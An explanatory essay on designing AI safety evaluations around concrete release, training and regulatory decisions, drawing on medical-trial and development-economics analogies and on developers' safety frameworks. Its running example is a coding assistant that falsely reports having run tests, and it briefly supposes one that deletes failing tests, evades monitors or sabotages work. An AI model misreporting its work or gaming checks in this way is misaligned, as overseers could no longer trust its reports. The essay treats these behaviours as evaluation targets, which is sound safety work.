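# Designing AI safety experiments around specific regulatory or deployment decisions

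## What does it mean to design an experiment around a decision?

Developers of large AI models, and the public bodies that oversee them, test those models for dangers, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They do this with *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for possible systemic risks. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask how much testing a regulator can justify demanding in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*.

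Designing an evaluation around a decision means starting from a choice that somebody has to make and working backwards to the test. An evaluation can instead start from a worry, an existing dataset, or an ability that turned up in the last model.

### The release-or-delay case

Take a developer that has just finished training a model. Its release committee meets at the end of the week and can either release the model now or hold it back while engineers build a filter against requests for help with dangerous biology. A researcher proposes a test. She would recruit people with no laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half an ordinary internet connection, and compare how well the two groups plan a difficult procedure. (This is a measurement of *uplift*: how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the tools they already have.)

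Before anyone recruits a participant, the chair asks the committee members what they would do with each result. If the group with the model does no better than the control group, they will release the model. If it does much better, they will also release it, because customers have signed contracts for the date and no member would vote to break them. The test therefore has no value for this decision. The consequences depend on how the committee votes and what the model is really like, and the test would change neither, so it would only use up money and time. More participants, a better control group or blind grading would not help, because they would only make the committee surer of a quantity that does not affect its vote.

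Now suppose there are no contracts, and enough members say that a large advantage for the model group would change their minds. The same test, at the same cost, is now *decision-relevant*, meaning that at least one of its possible results would change which option the decision-maker takes.

| Situation of the committee | Model group does much better | Model group does no better | Decision-relevant? |
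|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts fix the release date | Release | Release | No |
| The law demands the filter anyway | Delay | Delay | No |
| The vote is open | Delay | Release | Yes |

Which result would change the committee's decision depends on how its members lean beforehand. Members who lean towards release would change their minds only if the result were alarming, and those who lean towards delay only if it were reassuring.

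Sometimes a test result can change a decision only in combination with another result. A committee might delay deployment only if the model helps novices *and* testers can get past its refusals. The two tests then need to be assessed as a pair. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses a similar running example, in which a decision-maker must allow or refuse deployment. One of its early questions is whether the evaluation will be the sole basis for the decision or will go to experts for analysis.

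A study that is worth nothing to this choice may still be useful for another. The uplift study, for example, might help the engineers decide which requests the next filter should block. *From More to Better* (2026) makes the same distinction for software products. An evaluation of one debugging task can help developers repair a coding agent without affecting the launch decision, while a rare but damaging failure may be enough to block a launch even when average quality has improved. On this view, each measure should have a clear role in some decision, though not necessarily the decision to launch.

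### The vocabulary

The *decision-maker* is the person or body that will choose between named options, such as a developer's release committee or a regulator. Programme evaluation, the older field that assesses public programmes, has a strict standard for who qualifies. BetterEvaluation's *Identify who are the primary intended users of the evaluation* limits intended users to specific people in specific posts who can change something, which excludes the general audience and most people with a stake. By that standard, the head of a named agency can be the decision-maker for a test, but "policymakers" cannot. The decision-maker can also be outside the developer, such as a hospital choosing whether to buy a diagnostic assistant. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), evaluations today mostly serve model developers and product teams, while the people and institutions closest to deployment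 have evidence needs of their own.

*Options* are the courses of action actually open to the decision-maker, such as "hold the model back until the filter works", rather than general aims like "take biology more seriously". Adding an option can make a test useful when its result would not otherwise change the decision. For example, if the committee with the contracts could release to a few vetted customers first and still honour its dates, it might choose to do that after a bad result.

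A *decision rule* is fixed before the test and specifies which option follows from each result. The open committee's rule might be to delay release if the model group clearly outperforms the internet group, and to release otherwise. "Clearly" implies a threshold, which no measurement can supply by itself. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that people judge the results of any evaluation against a normative baseline, such as whether a system is "safe enough".

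Two kinds of threshold are common. A *risk threshold* is the level of expected harm above which an option is unacceptable. A *capability threshold* is the level of model ability at which stronger safeguards or another response becomes necessary. Committees care about harm, but safety tests do not measure it directly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes in an explainer that many of the available metrics are proxies for the risk. For example, testers do not carry out a biological attack to find out whether a model helps. The committee therefore has to write its rule in terms of capability, and argue separately that a model with that capability would create an unacceptable level of expected harm.

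Some developers have already done part of this work in a *frontier safety framework* (also called a "responsible scaling policy"), a published policy that links model capabilities to safeguards and release decisions. If a framework states a capability threshold and the response to it, much of the decision rule exists before anyone proposes a particular test.

A rule can produce two kinds of error. A *false pass* clears an unsafe model. The researcher's recruits might get little out of the model because they do not know how to question it, and a more practised user would later succeed. A *false alarm* flags an acceptable model, as when the better planners happen to land in the model group. For a given test, moving the threshold to make one error less likely makes the other more likely, and the right balance depends on how bad each error would be for the decision-maker. NAAIMES's *Automated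 Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice document from an international network of public AI institutes, illustrates the same tradeoff with a firm that uses software to screen job applicants. The firm may care most about not missing strong candidates, or most about keeping weak ones out, and it should test its software accordingly.

### What to settle before the test

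Three things need settling before anyone builds a test: the decision it will inform, the result that would change that decision, and the value of learning that result. The decision comes first, including who makes it, between which options, and by what date. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* explains that the decision at stake bears on all the parameters of an evaluation. For example, if a committee fears a determined misuser, a test in which each participant asks the model only one question is the wrong test.

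The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before choosing. Researchers need to estimate it before running a study, because they can't recover the money and time afterwards. A rough judgement that the result has some real chance of changing the decision, and that the change would matter, is enough at this stage.

The "in advance" requirement matters more for the result that would change the choice. Suppose the open committee runs the study without first agreeing on a decision rule. People with the model get further than people with the internet, but few of them finish a usable plan. A member who wanted to release argues that only finished plans count. A member who wanted to delay argues that any step gained is a step towards harm. Both thresholds are reasonable, and the committee could have adopted either in good faith before the results came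 in. Now everyone can see which vote each threshold produces. If the committee can choose its threshold after seeing the result, it can reconcile any result with what it already wanted, and a test that looked decision-relevant moves into the first row of the table.

Careful statistics do not prevent someone from choosing a threshold after seeing the result to get the decision they want. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. The result is well reported, but someone who sees it before choosing the threshold can put the whole interval above the threshold by choosing 70%, or below it by choosing 90%.

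Evaluators can fix the decision rule and still adjust other parts of the experiment. NAAIMES allows them to change prompts over successive runs when seeking the upper limit of a model's ability, so long as they document what they changed, why, and with what effect. Weidinger and colleagues also leave room for exploratory evaluation, open-ended probing that may raise a question nobody had thought to test. An exploratory finding could reasonably overturn a decision rule. Having a rule on record is still much better than having none, because the committee would have to give its reasons for departing from it.

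### Policy interest, rigour and persuasion

A study is decision-relevant if its result could change what someone does, though people often use the term for any study whose subject policymakers care about. Suppose a ministry asks its staff for a rough count of how often chatbots get election dates wrong. Ministers want to know and newspapers ask about it, but the ministry has no powers over chatbots and no bill in preparation, and no other body is waiting for the figure. Nobody will act differently, whatever the count is. The subject might become decision-relevant later if someone has a decision to make about it.

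Rigour is easy to mistake for relevance because it is valuable in itself. A university team could measure, with thousands of questions and very small error bars, how well a retired model solves school chemistry problems. Even if the work were flawless, it would have no decision to inform. Mougan and colleagues treat rigour as one of four criteria for whether an evaluation is informative about a risk, along with realism, specificity to the risk, and sensitivity to real differences in performance. A test so easy that every new model gets full marks fails on sensitivity no matter how well the evaluators run it, since everyone knows the score beforehand.

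A fairly crude test can also settle a choice. Mougan and colleagues discuss HonestCyberEval, a cheap test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities when given the code segments that contain them. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because real attackers get no such hint. Failure is more informative, because a model that fails even with the hint is unlikely to succeed in the wild. A regulator could therefore require the cheap test first, and require more expensive and realistic ones only if indicators of higher risk emerge. The inference from failure assumes that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability, since a capable model can also fail if it is badly prompted. Rigour still matters, because sloppy work produces false passes and false alarms, and it is worth paying for to the extent that it keeps the decision-maker from taking the wrong option.

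Some demonstrations are meant to persuade. Suppose a company that sells safety filters shows visitors at a trade fair a recording of an unfiltered model doing something alarming, which its staff picked from a large number of attempts. The visitors are impressed, but the outcome was never in doubt, because if that attempt had failed, the staff would have shown another. *Evaluation use and the importance of mapping the context*, a chapter in an evaluation textbook, makes a related distinction between instrumental use, when results contribute to policy or decision-making, and symbolic use, when the evaluation is caught up in a political game.

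Demonstrations can sometimes inform a decision. If a committee's rule is to delay whenever testers can get the model to do a certain thing *at all*, one genuine success is enough, even if testers went looking for it. But a hand-picked success doesn't show how often the thing happens, so it is of little use under a rule about frequency.

### Who recommends starting from the decision

Public AI institutes have only recently begun to agree that evaluations should be designed around decisions, and they agree only in part. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on the institutes' network discussions, records a consensus that evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run an evaluation. It leaves open the question of what evaluators should prioritise. By July the French institute,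 INESIA, had published an answer, which UK AISI summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA recommends that evaluators short of time, computing power or expertise first determine decision relevance, meaning what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then begin with light tests and go deeper only where there is a signal.

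The Canadian guidance accompanies the French post and refers readers to it on the decision and audience that an evaluation must inform. The guidance itself makes a milder request, that evaluators state why they developed an evaluation, which risks or opportunities it tests for, and what context of use it represents, such as a typical user or a malicious one who rephrases the same question hundreds of times. ISED also wants the level of detail to suit the audience. A developer may need the full list of vulnerabilities to fix them, but a public report should leave that list out.

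Other work uses thresholds to connect evaluations to decisions. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend reserving the more rigorous and costly safety evaluations for models that meet a predefined capability threshold or are headed for high-risk domains. The decision is whether to test further, and the threshold is set before the result is known. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) includes meaningful thresholds among the things evaluators need to judge whether a system is safe to deploy.

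Much of the guidance does not go this far, however. CSET's design process starts from a safety concern, then moves through what to measure, how to measure it, and what the results mean. NAAIMES requires a purpose, but comparing the capabilities of different models counts as one, and the document does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow it fully and produce a sound comparison that no decision depends on. Such a comparison may still be worthwhile if it has other uses, such as helping to explain how models work or to train a better one.

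## How does this differ from curiosity-driven and training-oriented research?

In *curiosity-driven research*, researchers try to explain how models work without a particular decision in mind. In *training-oriented research*, engineers use the results to adjust a model or its training. Either kind of study can look much like a test for a release committee, because it may use the same model, prompts and grading software. The differences become clear when researchers design a study of the same subject for each purpose.

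### Three studies of deception

Suppose a company's coding assistant sometimes tells users that it has run their tests when it has not.

An interpretability researcher (someone who studies the internal workings of models) wants to know why the model reports success when the tests never ran. It may have learnt from examples in which every piece of work ended with a cheerful summary. Or it may internally represent that the tests never ran and report success anyway. To distinguish these explanations, she builds an artificial environment in which the testing tool fails on half the tasks, and compares the model's internal activity between the two halves. She only needs the contrast, so it doesn't matter that no customer works in such an environment. If she finds something stranger, she will drop her original question and investigate that instead.

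An engineer preparing the next training run wants fewer false reports. He adds training examples in which the assistant admits that it skipped the tests. Then he compares the new *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the model at one point in training) with the previous one on the same 500 prompts. He needs a measure he can run every night that picks up small changes, so he uses prompts that often provoke the behaviour.

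The release committee has to choose between shipping the assistant now and holding it back until a separate program can check its claims about tests. A researcher working for the committee would measure how often false reports reach users doing ordinary work with the product's normal safeguards on, and compare that rate with the level the committee has set as acceptable. She should also ask what users would do during a delay. If they would keep using last year's assistant, and it makes false reports more often, delay is less safe than it looks.

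| | Explain the behaviour | Reduce it in the next training run | Inform the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why does the model make false reports? | Did the new training data help? | Is the rate low enough to release? |
| Comparison | The same model with one factor changed | The previous checkpoint | The acceptable level, and what users would have otherwise |
| Measure | Whatever separates the explanations | A cheap score that responds to small changes | False reports reaching users in realistic work |
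| Stopping point | One explanation survives, or a better question appears | Changes stop helping, or the run must start | The result is clear enough for the rule, or the agreed sample is complete |
| Form of the result | An account of the cause | The size and direction of a change | Release or delay |

None of these studies can easily replace another. The interpretability researcher might explain the problem correctly without learning how often users encounter it. The committee's study might measure that rate accurately but not help the engineer decide what to change.

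Training-oriented research does inform a decision, because the engineer uses the result to choose which data to keep. People go wrong when they apply that result to the committee's choice.

### Why an improvement between checkpoints is not enough

The engineer's result looks reusable because it measures the right behaviour and shows improvement. Suppose false reports fall from 40% of his prompts to 10%, and the committee has to decide whether the new checkpoint meets its limit of one false report per 1,000 conversations.

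The engineer can't tell them, because he chose his prompts to provoke false reports. Let *d* be the share of those prompts on which the model makes a false report, and *p* the share of real conversations that put the model under similar pressure. If the model makes no false reports in other conversations, the rate in actual use is *p* × *d*. The table gives this rate for three possible values of *p*.

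| Conversations with similar pressure (*p*) | Earlier checkpoint (*d* = 40%) | Later checkpoint (*d* = 10%) | Which checkpoint is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per 1,000 | 0.8 false reports per 1,000 | 0.2 per 1,000 | Both |
| 5 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 0.5 per 1,000 | Only the later one |
| 50 per 1,000 | 20 per 1,000 | 5 per 1,000 | Neither |

The later checkpoint is four times better in every row, because *p* cancels out when the engineer divides one rate by the other. He can therefore find out whether the new data helped without knowing anything about customers. The committee does need *p*, but his study doesn't measure it. If *p* is 2 per 1,000, the earlier checkpoint was already acceptable. If it is 50 per 1,000, even the later checkpoint is five times over the limit.

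*d* itself is also a problem because the engineer wrote his new training examples with those 500 prompts in mind. After several rounds, the model may have improved more on them than on anything else, so the committee would need fresh prompts even if it already knew *p*.

### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

Medical statisticians noticed in the 1960s that two trials of the same treatment could need different designs, depending on their purpose. *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (Schwartz and Lellouch, 1967) gave the two kinds of trial their usual names. An *explanatory* trial tests a hypothesis about how a treatment works, and a *pragmatic* trial helps someone choose between treatments.

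Merrick Zwarenstein retells their main example in the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*. Doctors want to test a drug that may make tumours more sensitive to radiation. Patients take it for 30 days and then have radiotherapy, while a control group has radiotherapy alone. The control group's radiotherapy should begin on day 31 if the doctors want to know whether the drug sensitises tumours, so that the groups differ only in the drug. It should begin at once if they want to know which treatment to prescribe, because no doctor would make a patient wait a month without a reason. The drug could do well in the day-31 trial and still be the worse choice if a month's delay harms patients more than the drug helps them.

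The purpose affects the rest of the design too. Explanatory trials often select patients who are likely to respond, exclude those who don't take their medicine reliably, and measure short-term changes in the body. Pragmatic trials take nearly everyone who might be offered the treatment and measure outcomes patients care about, such as survival. They keep patients who stop the treatment in the analysis, because patients also stop it in ordinary practice. Similarly, a release study should keep users who ignore the assistant's warnings in its analysis.

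Doctors can struggle to apply the results of an explanatory trial to their patients. *Making trials matter* gives the example of a doctor who wants to prevent a patient's second stroke and consults a large trial called HOPE. The organisers excluded patients for a long list of reasons, then dropped nearly one in ten of the rest during a run-in period before the main study. The doctor has to guess whether the result holds for their own patient.

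Two trials from 1986 show how much the choice can matter. Both tested streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in people who had just had a heart attack. The ISAM trial enrolled about 1,700 patients at specialist hospitals, excluded anyone over 75, gave the control group a placebo, and took elaborate measurements of heart muscle damage. It found no statistically significant difference in its declared main outcome, death within 21 days. The GISSI trial enrolled 11,806 patients in 176 coronary care units, more than 90% of all such units in Italy. It collected very little data and let the hospitals treat the control group as they normally would. Within 21 days, 10.7% of the patients on streptokinase had died, against 13% of the controls.

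The James Lind Library article concludes that ISAM contributed little to clinical decisions. That may be a little unfair to explanatory trials in general, since ISAM was also about one-seventh the size of GISSI, and a larger version might well have detected the effect on deaths. But GISSI could be so large partly because its organisers asked so little of each hospital.

Schwartz and Lellouch also proposed controlling only the chance of recommending the worse treatment. Trials usually guard against announcing a difference where none exists, but if two treatments work equally well, a doctor does no harm by picking either one. Dropping that safeguard cuts the number of patients needed by more than half, though clinical trialists have not adopted the idea. It might suit the engineer, who loses nothing by keeping either of two equally honest checkpoints. It would not suit the release committee,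 for which a false alarm is a real error because delay has drawbacks too.

Explanatory trials can still settle some practical questions. *Practicing outcome-based medical care using pragmatic care trials* argues that a treatment that fails under favourable conditions will not work in ordinary practice, but that success under those conditions does not generalise. HonestCyberEval, the cheap hacking test that gives a model a hint, is based on the same reasoning.

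Pragmatic trials also have limits. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* points out that an average effect gives no specific answer for an 80-year-old man with high blood pressure and kidney failure. A release study has the same weakness, because an acceptable average over all users of the coding assistant could hide a high rate at a hospital with unusual software. Most trials fall between the extremes, and researchers now use a tool called PRECIS to rate how pragmatic each design feature is.

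### Knowledge-focused and decision-focused evaluations

Development economists had a similar argument about randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. *Evaluations with impact* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2015) distinguished *knowledge-focused* evaluations, meant mainly to build general knowledge about programmes and theory, from *decision-focused* ones, which inform a specific choice by one organisation about a particular place and population, within a set period. In a decision-focused evaluation, the organisation asks for the study, and the evaluators fit it to the time and money available. They work closely with the decision-makers and do the study only if its likely benefit justifies the cost.

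One of their examples comes from Zambia, where health officials wanted more women to give birth in clinics. They were considering whether to offer "mama kits", small packages of goods worth about $4, to women who did. The evaluators based the sample size on this decision, making the trial just large enough to detect the effect at which the kits would be as cost-effective as other widely used health measures. In the three-month study, the kits raised clinic births by 47%, and the government added them to its list of essential medicines. The process took nine months from commission to policy change.

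Zambia's malaria centre later had four months to settle its guidelines for distributing 6 to 7 million bed nets. The existing rule required health workers to hang the nets in every home. A randomised study in three communities found that people would collect nets from places such as schools and churches, and would use them. The centre loosened the rule. The study and the policy work around it cost $150,000, and Shah and colleagues estimated possible savings of up to $2 million.

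In Cambodia, a charity tested whether loans would help rural households buy latrines. At the market price of $50, half of the targeted households bought one when they could borrow, compared with 12% when they had to pay up front. The study cost about $60,000 and gave the charity good reason to expand lending, but a practical obstacle remained. The charity wanted to sell at least 36,000 latrines on credit, and its lending partners could make only 10,000 loans a year.

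Shah and colleagues contrast these with a knowledge-focused study from India that had a striking result but little effect on policy. Regular immunisation camps raised the share of fully immunised children from 6% to 18%, and adding small rewards for attending raised it to 39%. The rewards also halved the cost per child. Eight years later, nobody had expanded the programme on a large scale, and the charity that ran it immunised only 1,324 children in 2014. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the fact that nobody who could act on the evidence was waiting for it.

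They offer two more general reasons why such studies have trouble informing policy. One is delay. In a sample of 113 evaluations, the average study appeared more than four years after data collection ended, while government-commissioned evaluations took about a year. The other is that results often don't carry over to new settings. When several studies tested the same programme for the same outcome, the standard deviation of their results averaged 1.9 times the mean, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.5 in medicine. In Kenya, researchers simultaneously tested two versions of a scheme for hiring teachers on short contracts, one run by a charity and the other by the government. Test scores rose under the charity's version but barely changed under the government's.

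### Two objections from economists

Markus Goldstein, an economist at the World Bank, replied that the distinction is "not really helpful". Policymakers he works with want to know whether people will sign up for a programme, what it does, and why. Academics study the same questions, although he concedes that some experiments designed to isolate a theoretical point have no use in the near or medium term. He also thinks the complaint about delay is exaggerated, because researchers can share results with the people running a programme long before publication. This seems right, and sharing early takes little effort. An interpretability team could tell the release committee what it has found before publishing it.

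He responds to the question of whether results carry over by saying that policymakers know their own circumstances and adapt what they learn. This works better for lessons about how a programme works than for the size of its effect. A ministry can read the Kenyan study and prepare for trouble with the teachers' union, which had campaigned against the government's version. But it can't tell from the study how much its own scores will rise, which it would need to know to apply a decision rule with a threshold.

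Goldstein's stronger point is that evaluators who look only at the outcome a programme was built for can overlook large effects elsewhere, as when a health programme changes how much people work. A release study could fail in the same way. If it counted only false claims about running tests, and the new assistant had begun to delete the tests that fail, the committee would still see an excellent result.

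The Center for Global Development's *Using “Random” Right* (2015) is much more favourable to the distinction. Its reviewer had argued against the enthusiasm for randomised trials for about 20 years, and had taught three of the four people whose paper he was reviewing. He adds a third category, *accountability-focused* evaluation, in which a funder asks an outsider whether an organisation's work is worth funding. He argues that no single study can serve knowledge, decisions and accountability at once. An evaluator who helps an organisation improve from the inside can't also be an independent judge whose findings may end its funding, and organisations will resist being judged this way.

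For AI companies, "decision-focused" research covers two quite different arrangements. A developer's own evaluators can work with its release committee and fit their test to the committee's schedule. A regulator deciding whether to block the release needs evaluators whom the developer does not control. The developer would have good reason to welcome the in-house study and resist the regulator's, even if both used identical prompts.

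### How often do undirected results reach a decision?

The best-known count in the development debate comes from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. By 2015 it had supported 626 evaluations. Its website listed seven types of programme that had been expanded, in 15 instances altogether, after a J-PAL trial showed that they worked. Dean Karlan, who founded a similar organisation, gave a comparable estimate for the two networks together of five to ten things with clear and consistent evidence, out of five or six hundred trials.

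Seven out of 626 is about 1%, but this isn't a success rate, because several trials may test one type of programme and recent trials had had little time to affect anything. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete and leaves out programmes dropped after a bad result. Some of the programmes presumably did not work, in which case doing nothing was the right response.

The larger gap is that there is no matching count for decision-focused studies. Shah and colleagues describe several successful ones, all by IDinsight, the evaluation organisation where all four authors worked, but they don't say how many such studies there were in total. They call their paper a concept piece, based mainly on their colleagues' experience, with 27 interviews of people they picked from their own networks. The figures support the claim that undirected studies seldom lead straight to a large programme,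 but they can't be used to estimate how much better directed studies do.

In AI safety the argument has relied more on opinion. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* announced grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better tests of what models can do, with applications open until April 2025. A commenter on the forum where it appeared objected that tests in the style of Cybench and RE-Bench, which measure skill at hacking and at AI research, support no conclusions relevant to decisions. The funder replied that they are useful but imperfect proxies for abilities that matter to the largest risks. It described scores as inputs to developers' safety frameworks and to proposals for regulation, not as exact guides to action, and said the tests need to become harder and more robust before anyone can rely on them. Neither side offered a count of decisions that a benchmark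 had changed.

The two were partly arguing about whether developers would act on test results. A benchmark score becomes decision-relevant when someone ties it to an option. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the full version of the call under the funder's newer name, describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises an action, such as pausing training, if a model reaches a certain capability. A score that counts towards such a threshold can change a decision, even if the benchmark's builders had no decision in mind. But the commenter also regarded developers' frameworks as a cover for continuing development. Anyone who believes that will expect no score to change anything important, and a better benchmark would not persuade them otherwise. Evidence about what developers do when a model crosses a threshold would bear on the disagreement.

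### What undirected research supplies

Decision-focused studies often depend on earlier research that wasn't designed to inform a particular decision. The mama-kit trial lasted three months and could not have recorded enough deaths to be useful, so it measured clinic births instead. The evaluators used existing Zambian evidence on how clinic births affect maternal deaths to estimate a cost of $3,414 per death averted.

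The release committee may come to depend on the interpretability researcher in much the same way. If she finds an internal signal that reliably accompanies false reports, the committee's evaluators could use it to check far more conversations than people could read. According to Open Philanthropy, researchers also don't yet understand the way many abilities grow as models get larger, how different abilities relate to one another, or how much later improvements will add to a finished model. Without that knowledge, an evaluation describes a model as it was when tested and gives the committee little idea of what the next one will do.

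Undirected research can also inform decisions that nobody anticipated. Between 1998 and 2001, a charity gave deworming drugs to about 30,000 children in 75 Kenyan schools, in stages that let economists measure the effects. Years later, the research led to an organisation that helps governments run deworming programmes, which treated 37 million children in Kenya and India in the 2013–14 school year. The study's influence did not come from its results alone, since economists still dispute them and the researchers campaigned hard for expansion. But nobody planning the study in 1998 could have known which officials would use it.

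Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use research, thought that most of its influence was more diffuse than this. In her 1977 article on the "enlightenment function" of social research, she argued that officials use research mostly to understand what kind of problem they face, and less often to find a solution. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes seven ways of using research, and direct application to a decision is only one of them. Davies and Nutley, in the William T. Grant Foundation's *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, also criticise the picture of a lone decision-maker who starts with a question, looks up the evidence and applies it.

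The coding assistant is a plausible example. The committee has been asking how often the assistant makes false reports. If the interpretability researcher shows that it makes them because training never rewarded admitting failure, the members may start to worry about every task on which the assistant could fail without reporting it. No vote would change, but they would ask for a different test next time. Someone counting changed decisions would record her study as having no effect.

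If Weiss is right, counts like J-PAL's understate the effect of undirected research, possibly by a lot. But her view is hard to test, because almost any study might have shifted somebody's thinking, and mistaken ideas can spread in the same gradual way as sound ones. Her view is a good reason to fund a body of research, but a much weaker defence of a particular study that its supporters promised would settle a particular decision.

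### When each kind is the better choice

A test should be designed for a specific decision when a named person must soon choose between known options and the result could change that choice. The evaluators have to accept that the result may be of little use elsewhere, or even for the next model. Training-oriented research makes sense when engineers have something they can adjust and a measure that changes with the behaviour they care about. They can make progress without defining an acceptable level of that behaviour, but the committee will need one before it can use their work.

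Curiosity-driven research is the better choice when nobody can yet say what the options are, or when no trustworthy measure exists. A committee that can't tell an honest mistake from a deception would gain little from a precise count that combines the two. Shah and colleagues themselves recommend knowledge-focused studies for new kinds of programme, questions of theory, and results likely to hold in many places, such as those on vaccines. In AI, the equivalent of a new place is often a new model. If many models make false reports for the same reason, finding that reason could be worth more than measuring how often any one of them does so.

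One project can serve more than one purpose if everybody agrees which comes first. Several people told Shah and colleagues that they had asked for a study to help with a decision, but that its aim had shifted towards general knowledge as they worked with the evaluators. The release committee's researcher can save her transcripts for the interpretability team with very little extra work. But if she replaces the customers' tasks with the broken testing tool because the data would be more interesting, the committee will no longer learn how often its customers encounter the problem.

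## Which decisions can a result inform?

By late 2026, company executives, their boards, the European Commission and officials in a few American states could all act on the result of an AI safety test. A result that is enough for one of them to make a decision may be useless to another, partly because some write rules, some apply a rule to a single model, and some have to enforce a rule against a developer that objects.

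### Writing, applying and enforcing a rule

A rule might require developers to filter biology questions once a model scores above 60% on a certain test. The officials who write it need to know how scores relate to harm across many models. They can't choose the threshold from a single model's score, but they might be able to choose it from uplift studies on several models, if novices get further with the higher-scoring ones.

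Whoever applies the finished rule needs to determine whether a particular model, properly tested, scores above 60%. They can take the link between score and harm as given.

When a regulator bases enforcement on a test result, the developer's lawyers may dispute it by arguing that the evaluators prompted the model badly or stood to gain from the outcome. The regulator therefore needs a full record of the test, evaluators whose independence is hard to attack, and a result that another team can reproduce. A release committee that trusts its own staff needs much less.

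A recent proposal from OpenAI has problems with two of these jobs, setting limits and enforcing them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's leaders want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues. Anyone setting such limits would have to establish that perplexity tracks danger, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Enforcing the limits would be harder still, and the proposal leaves open how to do it. Perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures because they come from the company's internal code.

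### Who decides inside a developer

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what should follow for development and deployment. They work from Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.

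The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. To inform that vote, an experimenter would have to test competitors' models as well, because the argument depends on a comparison.

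OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the work differently. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting this framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages in a model's life, which are research, use by employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

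When a Google DeepMind model reaches an "alert threshold", company councils such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to the framework as quoted in a 2025 forum summary, *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The test result requires the company to choose a response but does not determine which one.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has committed to a full decision rule. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It relies on analysis and argument, so a test result is one premise in a case that people still have to judge. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early post from the British government's AI Security Institute, described a firmer approach as a longer-term ambition. The institute aimed to attach a set of evaluations to each capability threshold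 and define in advance which results would exceed it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, describes setting score levels in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a capability threshold. If a model reaches them, staff look at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and make a "holistic judgment". A high score does not establish that the model has crossed the threshold, though a low one can help rule it out.

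However, OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. After a high score, the company assumes by default that the model is dangerous and applies safeguards, so an expensive follow-up study can change that decision only if it could convincingly show that the model is not dangerous.

This flexibility is useful because a test written for last year's model may be too easy for this year's. But it also lets a committee choose its threshold after seeing the result. Evaluators can prevent this in an individual study by asking the committee to write down a rule before the results are in, even if the framework contains none.

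### The developer's five choices

A test could affect five main choices that developers make. One is whether to publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model.

| Decision | Main options | When it comes up | A result that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Continue, pause, or tighten controls | Before and during the run | The model evades its monitors or tries to leave its test environment |
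| Internal use | Give employees access, limit the model's tools, or withhold it | When the model leaves the research stage | The model can sabotage work without reviewers noticing |
| Public release | Release, restrict to vetted users, or delay | Before launch | Novices gain a dangerous ability despite the safeguards |
| Release of weights | Publish or keep private | Before publication only | Outsiders could retrain the model to do something dangerous |
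| Level of safeguards | Keep or strengthen | When a model may have crossed a threshold | Testers can get past the current safeguards |

The timing in the table is fairly standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

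**Training runs.** Decisions about training became much more prominent in 2026. In August, OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning* (training by rewarding a model for successful behaviour). According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wanted to do smaller training runs and evaluations first, to see how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. That evidence is useful only if results from small runs predict results from large ones, which an evaluator would need to argue separately.

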